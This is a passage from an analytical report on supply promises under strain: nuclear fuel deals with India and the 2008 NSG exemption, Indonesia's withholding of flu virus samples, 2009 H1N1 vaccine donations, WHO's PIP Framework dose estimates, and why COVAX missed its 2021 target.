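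France supplied the fuel until 1993. China and later Russia followed, and Russia's shipments drew protests from other members of the suppliers' group. Spare parts also remained a problem. In August 1983, a year after the fuel deal, nine US senators submitted a resolution on exports of reactor components (Congressional Record, 1983).

India therefore had a source of fuel for the rest of the 1963 agreement's term, and on that measure it got much of what it had been promised. But the United States did not keep its guarantee itself. India needed another supplier willing to provide fuel on terms the American government could no longer offer, and the United States had to agree to the change.

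### How recipients responded

India already wanted a nuclear industry that foreign governments could not stop, and the cut-offs strengthened the case for one. It had trouble finishing the Rajasthan reactors without Canada. But it later built four more of the same basic design with no Canadian help, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. In 1977 it opened a second reprocessing plant, at Tarapur.

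The same year, India learned that the suppliers' group planned to invite it to join. A senior official at the foreign ministry advised against joining. India would be there "less as potential supplier than as potential customer", he wrote, and the purpose of the invitation was to make India accept safeguards. India decided to decline if the invitation came. It still restrained its own exports. The head of its atomic energy department told American diplomats that India had turned down requests for sensitive technology from Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, but he warned that this restraint might not last.

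Argentina and Brazil had not joined the NPT, which they considered discriminatory because it let five states keep nuclear weapons. They objected that suppliers were now adding restrictions that no treaty contained, and that customers had no part in the decisions. Brazil had agreed in 1975 to buy reactors, enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany, and it kept the deal despite American pressure on both Brazil and West Germany to drop it. Argentina and Brazil also started secret enrichment programmes. When Argentina revealed its plant in 1983, its officials said it was a response to the American refusal to supply enriched uranium. The United States had indeed refused, but the explanation was also convenient, since the programme had other attractions, including prestige.

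Pakistan lost more than either of them. It had signed a contract with France in December 1974 for a reprocessing plant, but France abandoned the contract four years later under pressure from the United States and the French foreign ministry. Pakistan had not tested a nuclear device, and India's test had made it feel less safe. But its government had started a weapons programme after the 1971 war, and the plant would probably have helped it make a bomb. Pakistan turned instead to enriching uranium with smuggled equipment.

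Restricting supply slowed some of these programmes. It also gave recipients a reason to stop depending on suppliers, and a country that makes its own fuel has less to lose when a supplier threatens to cut it off.

### Who broke the bargain?

India complained that suppliers had broken their word. Canada and the United States replied that India had broken the bargain first, by making an explosive with a reactor and heavy water meant for peaceful work.

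In the dispute over CIRUS, the suppliers have the stronger case. They had told India before the test that they did not accept its interpretation of "peaceful purposes". India's defence also depends on the explosion having had a genuine civil use. Its scientists told the IAEA in 1975 that such explosions might help to extract oil and metals, but Sarkar calls oil exploration a façade. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Joseph Cirincione, an American proliferation specialist, wrote in 2006 that India now admitted it had tested a weapon design. If he is right, India broke its promise even under its own interpretation, which allowed only explosions for peaceful ends.

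The suppliers were careless, though. Canada had known since 1960 that it could not verify what happened to the plutonium, and it kept helping India build power reactors after Trudeau's warning. It could have insisted on clearer wording while India still needed its help with Rajasthan.

India's use of the CIRUS reactor does not justify how the United States treated Tarapur. The plutonium for India's bomb came from CIRUS, for which the Americans had supplied heavy water but no fuel. Opponents of the 1980 fuel shipment to Tarapur nevertheless argued that India had already used American fuel to make a bomb, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Voto de la Tarjeta de Evaluaciones* (1980), a guide to how members of Congress voted. India had accepted safeguards on Tarapur and was asking for fuel that the 1963 agreement guaranteed. The 1978 Act added a condition that India had never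 accepted, requiring inspections of facilities unrelated to the power station.

A defender of the Act could argue that Congress gave India two years to negotiate, and that no government can promise to ignore evidence that its exports are helping to spread the bomb. This is a good argument for changing the terms of new contracts, but a weaker one for changing existing contracts, because a buyer that has built its power station around one supplier's fuel cannot easily switch to another.

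Canada's embargo is the clearest evidence for India's side of the argument, even though it did not target India. Japan, West Germany and Italy had broken no promise to Canada, but Canada stopped shipping them uranium because of what another country had done. They were rich allies with other suppliers, and Canada wanted their business, so they soon got shipments restarted by accepting the new terms. Poorer customers could not count on the same treatment.

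### The exemption of 2008

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made full-scope safeguards a general condition of nuclear exports to states that the NPT does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states. India still refused them, and in 1998 it tested nuclear weapons openly. Yet in July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India, and on 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the condition. The *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the American-drafted decision by consensus. The members included Canada, Argentina and Brazil.

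India received the NSG exemption in return for commitments to separate its civil and military facilities, place the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, control its exports and refrain from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008). It did not have to join the NPT or give up its weapons. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported that the text does not directly mention future tests, although it incorporates a statement by India's foreign minister reaffirming the country's commitment to non-proliferation.

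Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". By then, the suppliers' interests had changed. The United States wanted India as a partner, and India offered a large market for reactors and fuel. The exemption is hard to explain if suppliers had simply been punishing a broken promise, since India had tested twice and received an exception that states with no tests did not get. It also does not fit a simple account of untrustworthy suppliers, because they reopened trade with a customer they had shut out for decades.

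Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with India in June 2010, according to NTI. The text, published by the Government of India (2023), limits cooperation to "peaceful and non-explosive purposes". The two governments' 1956 agreement had not explicitly ruled out explosive uses.

In August 2011 India complained about the suppliers again. Its foreign minister, S. M. Krishna, told parliament that he expected them to honour the 2008 exemption in full (domain-b, *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver*, 2011). The group had just tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, and India feared that members would use the new rules to deny it this technology.

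## Will the flu vaccine promises hold in a pandemic?

### Indonesia withholds its viruses

India's leverage over its nuclear suppliers came mostly from fuel they had already sent. In 2006, Indonesia had leverage because H5N1 bird flu had hit the country hard, and laboratories elsewhere needed samples of the virus to track how it was changing and to prepare vaccines.

Late that year, Indonesia stopped sending samples to WHO. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) reports that Indonesia was reacting to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia gave WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that developing countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the products that companies made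 from them.

Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses collected on its territory, borrowing its argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity. The United States replied that withholding samples endangered everyone and would violate the International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks that WHO's members had revised in 2005. Fidler thinks the Convention fits flu badly, because it rewards countries for looking after their plants and animals, whereas Indonesia wanted to eradicate this virus. But he finds Indonesia's legal position plausible. The revised regulations were not yet in force when the dispute began, and they never expressly require countries to share samples.

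The refusal brought offers within months. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. In May the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, asked WHO to work out a fairer system. Garrett and Fidler (2007) report in *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* that Indonesia resumed some sharing that September. They call the refusal potentially dangerous for public health everywhere.

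Vaccine companies also pledged to donate 110 million of the 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine that WHO planned to stockpile. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that these pledges "did not come to fruition". The 2009 pandemic had shown that a stored vaccine might match the next pandemic strain poorly, so the companies may have had a better reason than reluctance for not donating the doses.

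### The 2009 pandemic

WHO's members were still arguing over the new system when the H1N1 swine flu pandemic began in spring 2009. Developing countries wanted binding terms, but rich countries did not, and at least one news report said they feared losing their ability to order vaccine in advance. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) reports that rich countries then ordered almost all the H1N1 vaccine that companies could make.

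WHO spent the summer of 2009 asking for donations of H1N1 vaccine for developing countries. Two companies, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Sanofi, pledged a total of 120 million doses, according to KFF's *Nine Countries Pledge H1N1 Vaccine Donations To Developing Countries*. On 17 September the United States promised 10% of its supply, together with Australia, Brazil, Britain, France, Italy, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland. The United States had ordered 195 million doses, so its share was nearly 20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. will donate 10% of swine flu vaccine to developing countries* (2009). France's share was nine million, according to AFP's *US, Europe offer swine flu vaccine to nations in need* (2009). Carol Campbell reported in SciDev.Net that the nine countries could give cash instead of vaccine, and that the aim was to provide 300 million doses.

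The governments made these pledges when sharing seemed to require little sacrifice. A week earlier, American officials had announced that one dose, not two, would protect most adults, which roughly doubled the number of people each order could cover. The virus was also proving milder than many had feared. In *President Announces Plan to Expand Fight Against Global H1N1 Pandemic* (2009), the White House was confident of having enough vaccine for every American who wanted it, and promised to pass doses to WHO "on a rolling basis as vaccine supplies become available".

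Six weeks later, production problems had left the United States short of vaccine. On 28 October the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said the country would not donate vaccine until all at-risk Americans had access to it. Instead of the promised share of each delivery, other countries would get whatever remained after domestic needs were met. American cases were then near their autumn peak, when vaccine was most useful.

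Other governments were just as protective. Australia told CSL, its domestic manufacturer, to fill the Australian order before exporting to the United States, even though the United States was a paying customer. Canada had bought from a domestic company because it feared other governments would restrict exports, and it did not join the donation pledge. Canada's public health agency said it was still analysing its options, according to CTV News' *Canada vague on why it isn't donating H1N1 vaccine*.

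WHO's deployment programme delivered over 78 million doses to 77 countries between June 2009 and October 2010, according to *PIPDeploy*, a paper on a training exercise for vaccine campaigns. That is about a million doses per country. WHO's *Safety of pandemic vaccines* (2009) estimated that 16 countries running their own campaigns had already distributed around 80 million doses by 19 November 2009.

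The donated doses usually arrived late in the pandemic, and Gavi's *Lessons in preparing to distribute COVID-19 vaccine* gives this as one reason demand was lower than expected. In Africa, much of the deployment work finished only after WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, according to WHO AFRO's *H1N1 Vaccine Deployment in African Region*.

A proper delivery ratio for 2009 is hard to calculate because companies initially set no delivery date and governments promised doses only as they became available. The 78 million doses delivered were about a quarter of the 300 million that donors aimed for, and about half of what GSK, Sanofi, the United States and France pledged, not counting the other seven countries' pledges. Weak demand explains part of this shortfall, but demand was weak partly because the vaccine was late.

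Fidler argues that these donations did not come from real negotiations, because WHO and the developing countries could appeal only to fairness and solidarity. Countries with H1N1 cases had shared their viruses without asking for anything in return, so the companies already had the viruses they needed by the time vaccine was scarce.

### How the Framework works

The PIP Framework of 2011 was meant to settle the terms of this exchange before the next emergency. It works as follows:

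1. A country finds a flu virus that could cause a pandemic and sends a sample to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), WHO's network of public health laboratories.
2. The network analyses the virus and develops candidate vaccine viruses, which manufacturers can use to start production. It shares these with companies and governments, as WHO's *Influenza*, an explanation of the Framework, describes.
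3. A public online system records each transfer. A notice in the shipment tells a company or university outside the network that it must sign an SMTA2, the contract promising WHO something in return.
4. The company and WHO agree on what it will provide, and they review the contract at least every four years.
5. Manufacturers of flu vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network also pay WHO an annual partnership contribution in cash. WHO spends it on preparing countries for a pandemic, on responding to one, and on running the Framework.
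6. If a pandemic starts, the companies supply the promised products and WHO distributes them.

A vaccine maker can meet the SMTA2's minimum of two commitments without donating any doses, by reserving 10% of its output for WHO to buy and licensing its technology to a manufacturer in a developing country. The timetable is more favourable to WHO, which sets it under the model contract (WHO, *SMTA 2*) after consulting the Framework's advisory group and coordinating with the company.

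WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that WHO has signed more than 100 SMTA2s and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, along with up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and, as of December 2025, 250,000 diagnostic kits. WHO has also collected $350 million in partnership contributions and supported 86 countries. Even if all that money had gone to those countries, they would have received an average of only about $4 million each over the life of the Framework.

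Most of the 100 contracts promise no vaccine. An older WHO count lists 93, of which 76 are with universities and research institutes. These institutions do not have to offer anything in return, though 29 have offered something, mostly training. Two more contracts are with makers of diagnostic tests, and the other 15 are with vaccine and antiviral manufacturers, including five multinationals and the largest manufacturer in the developing world.

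WHO's 11% figure combines the doses that companies would donate with those WHO would have to buy. The split between the two could change WHO's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How many doses, and when

WHO surveys flu vaccine manufacturers every few years to estimate how much they could make in a pandemic. Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues report the latest survey in *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023*. They estimate that manufacturers could make 8.26 billion doses in 12 months in the best case and 4.13 billion in a moderate one. The moderate case assumes that each dose needs twice as much antigen, the ingredient that triggers immunity. Both cases assume that every factory runs at full capacity.

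To apply the 11% share to these estimates, we assume that WHO receives 11% of world output from the first batch onwards, and we count from the day manufacturers start production. Taaffe and colleagues expect the first doses after four to six months, so we use five. They also expect fairly even output after that, so we assume that factories release one-twelfth of their annual capacity each month. In the moderate case, that is 344 million doses a month, of which WHO would receive 38 million.

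| Months since production began | Months of output | WHO's doses so far, moderate case | WHO's doses so far, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 38 million | 76 million |
| 9 | 4 | 151 million | 303 million |
| 12 | 7 | 265 million | 530 million |

If the first doses took six months instead, WHO would have none at month 6 and 227 million at month 12 in the moderate case.

By month 9, WHO would have nearly twice as many doses in the moderate case as it delivered in the entire 2009 pandemic. But most vaccines against a pandemic H5N1 strain would probably require two doses per person, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, an article on the industry's role in preparing for pandemics. The 265 million doses would then protect about 132 million people, or 3.5% of the population of low- and lower-middle-income countries. The best case would protect about 7%. Even if every company kept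 its promise, most people in these countries would get no vaccine from WHO in the first year.

Buying vaccine could also cost WHO more than all the partnership contributions it has collected since the Framework began. If it had to buy half of the 265 million doses at $3.54 each, the median price of a common type of seasonal flu vaccine in lower-middle-income countries in 2022, it would need about $470 million.

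The example may still overstate how many doses WHO would get, because it applies the 11% to the whole world's output. Taaffe and colleagues list 32 established manufacturers, but WHO's older count has only 15 agreements with vaccine and antiviral makers. If the 11% applies only to companies that have signed, WHO would get fewer doses.

Production could also fall short. Manufacturers would grow about 84% of the vaccine in chicken eggs, and a bird flu pandemic might kill the hens. Only 53% of manufacturers expect to have enough eggs and other supplies to reach full output. Promising WHO a percentage of production keeps it from being last in the queue, but WHO would still receive fewer doses if production fell.

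### What could stop the doses

These contracts are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The evidence on whether companies would deliver comes from what governments and manufacturers did before the contracts existed, and from the contracts' terms.

Governments are probably the greatest threat to these promises. A company signs the SMTA2, but the country where it makes the vaccine can ban exports or requisition the doses. High-income countries have 18% of the world's people and about 80% of the capacity to make pandemic flu vaccine, while WHO's African Region has no factories that make it. The Framework requires little of these governments. On vaccine made between pandemics, for example, WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022) says only that they "should urge" manufacturers to set some aside.

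If every high-income country kept all the vaccine made on its territory for the first year, and WHO's contracts covered factories everywhere equally, WHO would have about 54 million doses by month 12 in the moderate case, fewer than it delivered in 2009, instead of 265 million. This assumption is extreme, since some rich countries would probably allow exports, as they eventually did in 2009. But a company could argue that an export ban excused it from delivering, and whether WHO could object would depend on the force majeure clause they had negotiated.

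Governments can also get ahead of WHO by signing advance purchase agreements, which reserve a product's future output for the buyer, often before the product exists. GSK has agreed to reserve 85 million doses of its pandemic flu vaccine for 12 European countries, according to Fierce Pharma's *With an eye on future pandemics*. GSK also has agreements with the United States, Canada and WHO.

A manufacturer can honour both kinds of contract if it produces enough, but they may conflict over who gets the first batches. A hypothetical company that makes 20 million doses a month and has promised 200 million to governments could fill those orders in ten months if it gave WHO nothing. If it gives WHO 10% of each batch, the governments have to wait about eleven months. The extra month is a short delay, but a government whose hospitals were full might not accept it. If the company served the governments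 first, WHO could take it to arbitration, but the worst of the pandemic would probably be over before the arbitrators ruled.

The contracts also depend on companies needing WHO's viruses. Manufacturers of most flu vaccines need a physical virus to grow, but recombinant vaccines, which are made by putting flu genes into insect cells, require only the virus's genetic sequence. A company can get the sequence from a database without receiving anything from WHO's laboratories, so it doesn't have to sign an SMTA2. WHO's members partly closed a related gap in 2019, when they amended the contract so that some companies must sign if they use the virus material indirectly, but a sequence does not count as virus material.

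This gap is small at present. Taaffe and colleagues found only two manufacturers of recombinant flu vaccine, and all cell-based methods together make up 16% of pandemic capacity. The gap could widen if manufacturers adopt mRNA vaccines, which also need only a sequence. None of them had licensed one for flu when the survey appeared. A recombinant manufacturer can have purified antigen in 38 days, while conventional vaccines take 23 or 24 weeks from strain to finished product. Testing and licensing may use up much of that lead, but if they don't, the earliest doses could come from companies that owe WHO nothing.

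The United States formally left WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. This does not cancel any SMTA2, because the contracts are between WHO and companies. CSL and Sanofi both make flu vaccine in the United States, and any contract either has signed would still bind it. But the American government now has less stake in WHO's success and would lose less by holding back exports. It might also share viruses less readily, which matters because H5N1 has spread through American poultry and dairy farms. American laboratories could still exchange samples directly with other countries, but companies that received viruses that way might not have to sign WHO's contract.

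### The case for the Framework

Defenders of the Framework can point to its adoption as an achievement. Fidler wrote in May 2010 that he could see no clear path to a global agreement on flu vaccines, but WHO's members adopted the Framework unanimously a year later. He also predicted that rich countries would guard their freedom of action more closely in a severe pandemic than in a mild one. Rich countries did secure most of the early COVID-19 vaccine, but the Framework covers only influenza, so it didn't require companies to supply WHO with any of those doses.

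WHO argues that signing contracts in advance gives it predictable access to vaccines, drugs and tests when they are most needed. In 2009 it had to ask for donations after rich countries had placed their orders. Now, manufacturers that sign agree to share before anyone knows which strain will spread or how deadly it will be, and so before they know how much they will have to give up. The four-year reviews are meant to keep the contracts usable, for instance when a company changes how it makes its vaccine.

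Some of the benefits also do not depend on a pandemic. Companies have already paid money into the Framework, and an export ban cannot take it back. In *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* (April 2026), Huvos accepts that these funds are limited but says they supplement other money and have strengthened laboratories, regulators and pandemic planning. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits this support with helping his agency become the first in Africa to reach WHO's third level of maturity for regulating both vaccines and medicines. A country with a capable regulator can approve a new vaccine faster, which would have helped in 2009.

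On WHO's anniversary page, Mexico's representative calls the Framework a "pristine example" of putting access and benefit sharing on an equal footing. Its admirers want to extend the idea to other diseases, but WHO (2026) reported in July that its members had still not agreed on the terms for doing so under the new Pandemic Agreement.

Recipients would be better protected from export bans if they could make vaccine themselves. Between 2007 and 2019, a separate WHO programme helped 14 manufacturers in developing countries build or expand flu vaccine production, and nine got a vaccine approved. Six, in countries including Brazil, India and Vietnam, can still make about 275 million doses a year in the moderate case, compared with the 454 million that WHO's 11% share would come to over a full year of output. A rich country's export ban would not stop the six manufacturers' doses, but their own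 governments could also keep them for domestic use.

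## Why did COVAX miss its 2021 target?

COVAX had no equivalent of the flu contracts, so it had to compete for doses during the emergency against governments that wanted them for their own citizens. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and shipped fewer than half of them.

### The plan

In Davos in January 2020, Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, discussed the Wuhan outbreak with Richard Hatchett, head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a foundation that pays for vaccine development. Hatchett had watched rich countries buy up the swine flu vaccine in 2009 and wanted a system that served everyone, according to *How Covax failed on its promise to vaccinate the world*, an October 2021 investigation by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that drew on internal documents. CEPI, Gavi and WHO launched COVAX in April 2020.

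Gavi planned to spread its advance purchase agreements across several manufacturers. Donors would subsidise 92 of the roughly 190 participants, and the rest would pay for their own doses. A single buyer for all of them could hope for better terms than most would get alone. COVAX would then divide the vaccine by population under rules WHO drew up. Each country was to receive enough for 20% of its people, starting with those most at risk, before any country received more.

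Rich countries had a selfish reason to join COVAX. If a government ordered from only two or three companies, those vaccines could all fail, and COVAX's wider choice would insure against that. In return, COVAX would get money early and more bargaining power from its large orders.

COVAX's designers expected rich countries to also buy vaccine outside it, but did not foresee how much or how fast. This is one of the main findings of *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation commissioned by Gavi's board. The United States, the European Union, China and Russia chose not to buy through COVAX. Britain joined, but also ordered more than five doses per person directly from manufacturers.

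COVAX was most valuable as insurance before anyone knew which vaccines would work. More worked than governments had expected, so rich countries that had ordered several had spare doses and little need for COVAX.

At first, COVAX also divided up its doses without considering what countries had bought elsewhere. In June 2021, it sent Britain about 530,000 doses, although about 60% of people there had already received a first dose. The whole of Africa received only four times as many that month. In September, COVAX began to favour countries with low vaccination coverage.

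### The shortfall

In January 2021 COVAX forecast that it would have almost 2.3 billion doses that year, well above its target. Its first international shipment reached Ghana on 24 February, and over the next six weeks it sent 38 million doses to about 100 countries. Deliveries then slowed sharply. COVAX cut its forecast to 1.425 billion in September and to between 800 million and 1 billion in November. By 31 December it had shipped 957 million.

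| Recipients | Target for 2021 | Shipped by 31 December | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 subsidised countries | 950 million | 833 million | 88% |
| Self-financing countries | 950 million | about 110 million | 12% |
| Reserve for people in humanitarian crises | 50 million | 3.2 million | 6% |
| Total | 2 billion | 957 million | 48% |

These figures come from Cooper and colleagues, whose numbers for the three groups do not quite add up to their totals. About four-fifths of the missing doses were meant for self-financing countries, which got only about 2% of their vaccine from COVAX. The overall ratio of 48% therefore makes the loss to poorer countries look larger than it was.

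The 88% figure for the subsidised countries overstates COVAX's performance, though. COVAX had shipped only about 330 million doses to all countries by early October, so roughly two-thirds of the year's doses went out in the last three months. About half of the year's supply came from donations, which the original plan did not include. COVAX's own purchases supplied only about a quarter of the two-billion-dose target.

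Some self-financing countries needed the doses too. Officials in Brazil and Colombia told the evaluators that COVAX's deliveries in mid-2021 were so late that the countries had to vaccinate their priority groups with doses from other sources.

### India's halt to exports

COVAX relied most heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In 2020 Gavi ordered 200 million doses from it at $3 each and paid half the price in advance, using money that the Gates Foundation put at risk. The advance helped the company expand its capacity. Further orders and options brought the planned total to about 1.1 billion doses. The Serum Institute was due to supply 64% of the vaccine in COVAX's first three allocation rounds, which covered the first five months of 2021.

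In March 2021, as infections surged, India's government effectively banned vaccine exports. In late September it said it expected to resume shipments to COVAX in October.

In an internal forecast from April, COVAX expected up to 560 million doses from Indian manufacturers by September, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. If those doses had arrived on top of what COVAX did receive, it could have shipped well over 800 million by early October instead of 330 million. That is a rough upper limit, since donors might have given less if India had kept exporting. Even so, the halt in Indian exports explains more of the mid-year shortage than any other single event.

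Most of the doses that India kept went to its own people. By October 2021 the Serum Institute had supplied an estimated 867 million doses to India's vaccination programme. India was also one of the 92 subsidised countries, but COVAX had committed only 180 million doses to it. The government was facing a deadly second wave in a poor country, so it had a much better excuse than a rich country that held on to spare vaccine. But Gambia's officials were still getting daily calls from people who wanted vaccine, and they had none to give.

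The Serum Institute couldn't overrule its government, whatever its contract with Gavi required. The flu contracts have the same weakness.

Critics say that COVAX should have foreseen this. UNICEF, which handled much of the purchasing and shipping, warned in a confidential briefing in the summer of 2020 that COVAX might depend too much on Indian manufacturing. COVAX replied that rich countries had already ordered all the other capacity. Cooper and colleagues think relying on India was reasonable at the time, because it isn't clear that anyone else could have supplied as much in early 2021. If so, COVAX depended on India partly because of rich countries' earlier orders.

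### Buyers ahead in the queue

By August 2020, when the Serum Institute was COVAX's only contracted supplier, the United States had signed deals with at least six vaccine developers that entitled it to 800 million doses. At the end of 2020, COVAX had binding agreements for 370 million doses, less than a fifth of its target. It signed with Pfizer for only 40 million doses in January 2021, and with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson in May.

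It is harder to show that manufacturers put COVAX behind customers who had ordered later. Many people interviewed for the 2023 evaluation believed that manufacturers did this, but no company has admitted it. The companies had a motive, since COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine when rich countries paid about $20.85 on average. But COVAX also signed late, and a study of other buyers found that the date of signing had the most influence on when doses arrived.

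Most of COVAX's contracts gave only indicative delivery dates, so it could do little when a shipment was late. The European Union, whose AstraZeneca doses were also late, sued the company. The evaluators doubt that COVAX could have obtained stricter terms during a shortage, when manufacturers had other customers waiting.

The early bilateral purchases, whose size is well documented, probably did more than any queue-jumping to keep COVAX short of vaccine. They also left it with few alternatives when India stopped exporting.

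### Slow factories, late money and other export controls

COVAX ended 2021 some 470 million doses short of the 1.425 billion it had forecast in September. India's export halt alone is a poor explanation for that shortfall because it began more than five months before the forecast, although the forecasters may have been counting on exports to resume.

Delays in production and approval probably explain part of the gap. AstraZeneca delivered more slowly than COVAX had expected. Gavi had also arranged for the Serum Institute to make 300 million doses of a vaccine from the American company Novavax, which regulators had yet to approve when exports stopped. In October COVAX still hoped to receive 400 million doses by the end of the year from Clover, a Chinese manufacturer it had signed with before its vaccine had WHO approval. Signing early was a sensible way to spread the risk, but it meant that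 COVAX could not ship some of the doses it had contracts for.

The evidence that late funding caused COVAX's failure is weaker. Gavi's rules required it to have money available before it made a binding commitment, and it began raising funds for the subsidised countries only in mid-2020. Some people inside Gavi insisted that this held up contracts. But some of its senior staff said that a lack of cash had never delayed a finished deal, and COVAX did not sign its large agreements with Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson until months after it had substantial funds. By the end of 2021, donors had pledged $10.1 billion for the subsidised countries and paid $8.2 billion of it. With more money in the summer of 2020, COVAX might have secured an earlier place in the queue, but it was unlikely to outbid the United States or the European Union.

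Like India, the United States was accused of blocking exports. Many people involved believed it had slowed vaccine production elsewhere in early 2021 by stopping exports of essential supplies to manufacturers. Cooper and colleagues report this as a widespread perception and do not estimate how many doses COVAX lost as a result, so it is hard to give this cause much weight.

### Doses that arrived but did not reach people

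A lack of money for vaccination campaigns did more harm after the doses arrived. Countries needed refrigerators, transport and trained staff. Gavi had expected others, notably the World Bank, to pay for most of this, and at first provided only $150 million. It approved another $775 million in June 2021, after countries and donors had warned about the shortfall, but little of that reached countries by the end of the year.

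By then, COVAX had delivered enough vaccine to give 22% of people in low-income countries at least one dose, but only 9% had received one from any source. Countries could not always run a vaccination campaign before the doses expired, and some people refused the vaccine because of rumours about it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sent back more than a million doses. Weak preparation also slowed some shipments, but it can explain only a small part of the missed target because vaccine was scarce for most of 2021.

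Shortages and weak demand also reinforced each other. Namibia's executive director of health said people had travelled long distances to vaccination centres, found no vaccine, and would not come back. In Nigeria, the official in charge of vaccination said the delays gave conspiracy theories more time to spread.

### What the evaluators could establish

The 2023 evaluation, which covers March 2020 to December 2021, concluded that COVAX missed its target mainly because it could not secure enough supply, and that its designers had been too optimistic about how rich countries and manufacturers would behave. The evaluation drew on documents, online surveys, interviews with people inside and outside COVAX, and closer studies of Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, India, Senegal and Vietnam. It also graded the strength of the evidence for each finding. However, few representatives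 of the 92 subsidised countries responded, so the countries that depended most on COVAX had less say in the findings than they should have.

The second evaluation, RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), covers COVAX's purchases through 2022 and 2023 and its help with vaccination from 2020 onwards. The evaluators used interviews, documents, six more country studies and a survey of 133 people in 62 countries. They had no comparison group, so they could describe how COVAX's work fitted the results but not measure what would have happened without it.

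Neither evaluation was fully independent. Gavi commissioned the first, and commissioned the second with the other organisations that ran COVAX. The 2023 report's first-named author was also deputy leader of the second team. Still, both reports are openly critical of COVAX and agree that it did not achieve equal access.

COVAX had distributed almost two billion doses to 146 countries by the end of 2023, two years after it had meant to reach that number. RTI International's report puts COVAX's share of global distribution at almost 13%, which matches its figures of 1.8 billion COVAX doses and 13.7 billion doses administered worldwide. The passage with those figures gives the share as approximately 8%, which appears to be an error.

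Once vaccine was plentiful, the share of people in the 92 subsidised countries who had completed the primary series (all the doses needed for initial protection) rose from 28% in January 2022 to 52% in November. COVAX was not responsible for all of that rise, because India and other countries also used vaccine from other sources. India's size also affects the average, which was 57% at the end of 2023 but only 49% without India. In low-income countries, just 36% of people had received even a first dose.

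### The cost in lives

A model by Watson and colleagues (2022) implies that about 156,900 more deaths could have been averted if every country had met COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021, and about 599,300 if every country had reached WHO's later goal of 40%. RTI International cites both numbers from a commentary by Wells and Galvani.

The estimate assumes, among other things, that countries could have used the extra vaccine, because it counts people vaccinated rather than doses shipped. In 2021, low-income countries received enough vaccine to give 22% of their people a first dose but vaccinated only 9%, so faster shipments alone would probably have saved fewer lives than the model's estimate.

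The model also depends on death counts, which many countries recorded badly. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021 based on officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Any estimate for the missed target would have the same uncertainty.

In modelling commissioned by Gavi, Imperial College London estimated that COVAX's vaccines averted 857,000 deaths in the subsidised countries by the end of 2021. The lives lost by missing the 20% goal would then equal a little under a fifth of the lives COVAX saved that year. This comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different scenarios. Moore and colleagues estimated that full sharing of vaccines among all countries would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Most of that larger loss would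 result from how governments divided the world's vaccines, which COVAX did not control.

### Was there a better alternative?

COVAX's defenders point out that the poorest countries had almost no other source of vaccine. COVAX supplied 79% of the vaccine that low-income countries received in 2021. Guinea, Mozambique, Rwanda and Somalia signed their own deals, but COVAX's doses reached them first and in larger quantities. The argument is weaker for subsidised countries with somewhat higher incomes, which, excluding India, got 62% of their vaccine from other sources.

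COVAX also did better than earlier efforts. In 2021 it shipped about twelve times as many doses as WHO's programme delivered during the whole 2009 pandemic. Low-income countries have typically waited years for new vaccines, but COVAX's first doses reached them within about three months of rich countries starting to vaccinate.

Some critics wanted a different design from the start. In April 2020 Els Torreele, who then ran a campaign on access to medicines at Médecins Sans Frontières, urged CEPI to make manufacturers agree in advance to supply the whole world, and to invest immediately in more factories. The Serum Institute deal shows that early investment could increase production, though most of the extra vaccine stayed in India. Brazil made more than half of its own vaccine supply under technology-transfer agreements. But COVAX had little bargaining power. The governments paying for research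 and factories could have set conditions, but they used their money to reserve doses for themselves.

COVAX could have criticised those governments publicly. Gavi mostly avoided this until late 2021 because it depended on rich countries for money and on manufacturers for vaccines, and it doubted that criticism would work. Cooper and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and find little evidence to support Gavi's doubts. Public pressure might have sped up some donations, but it seems less likely to have persuaded a government to give up doses before its own citizens were vaccinated.

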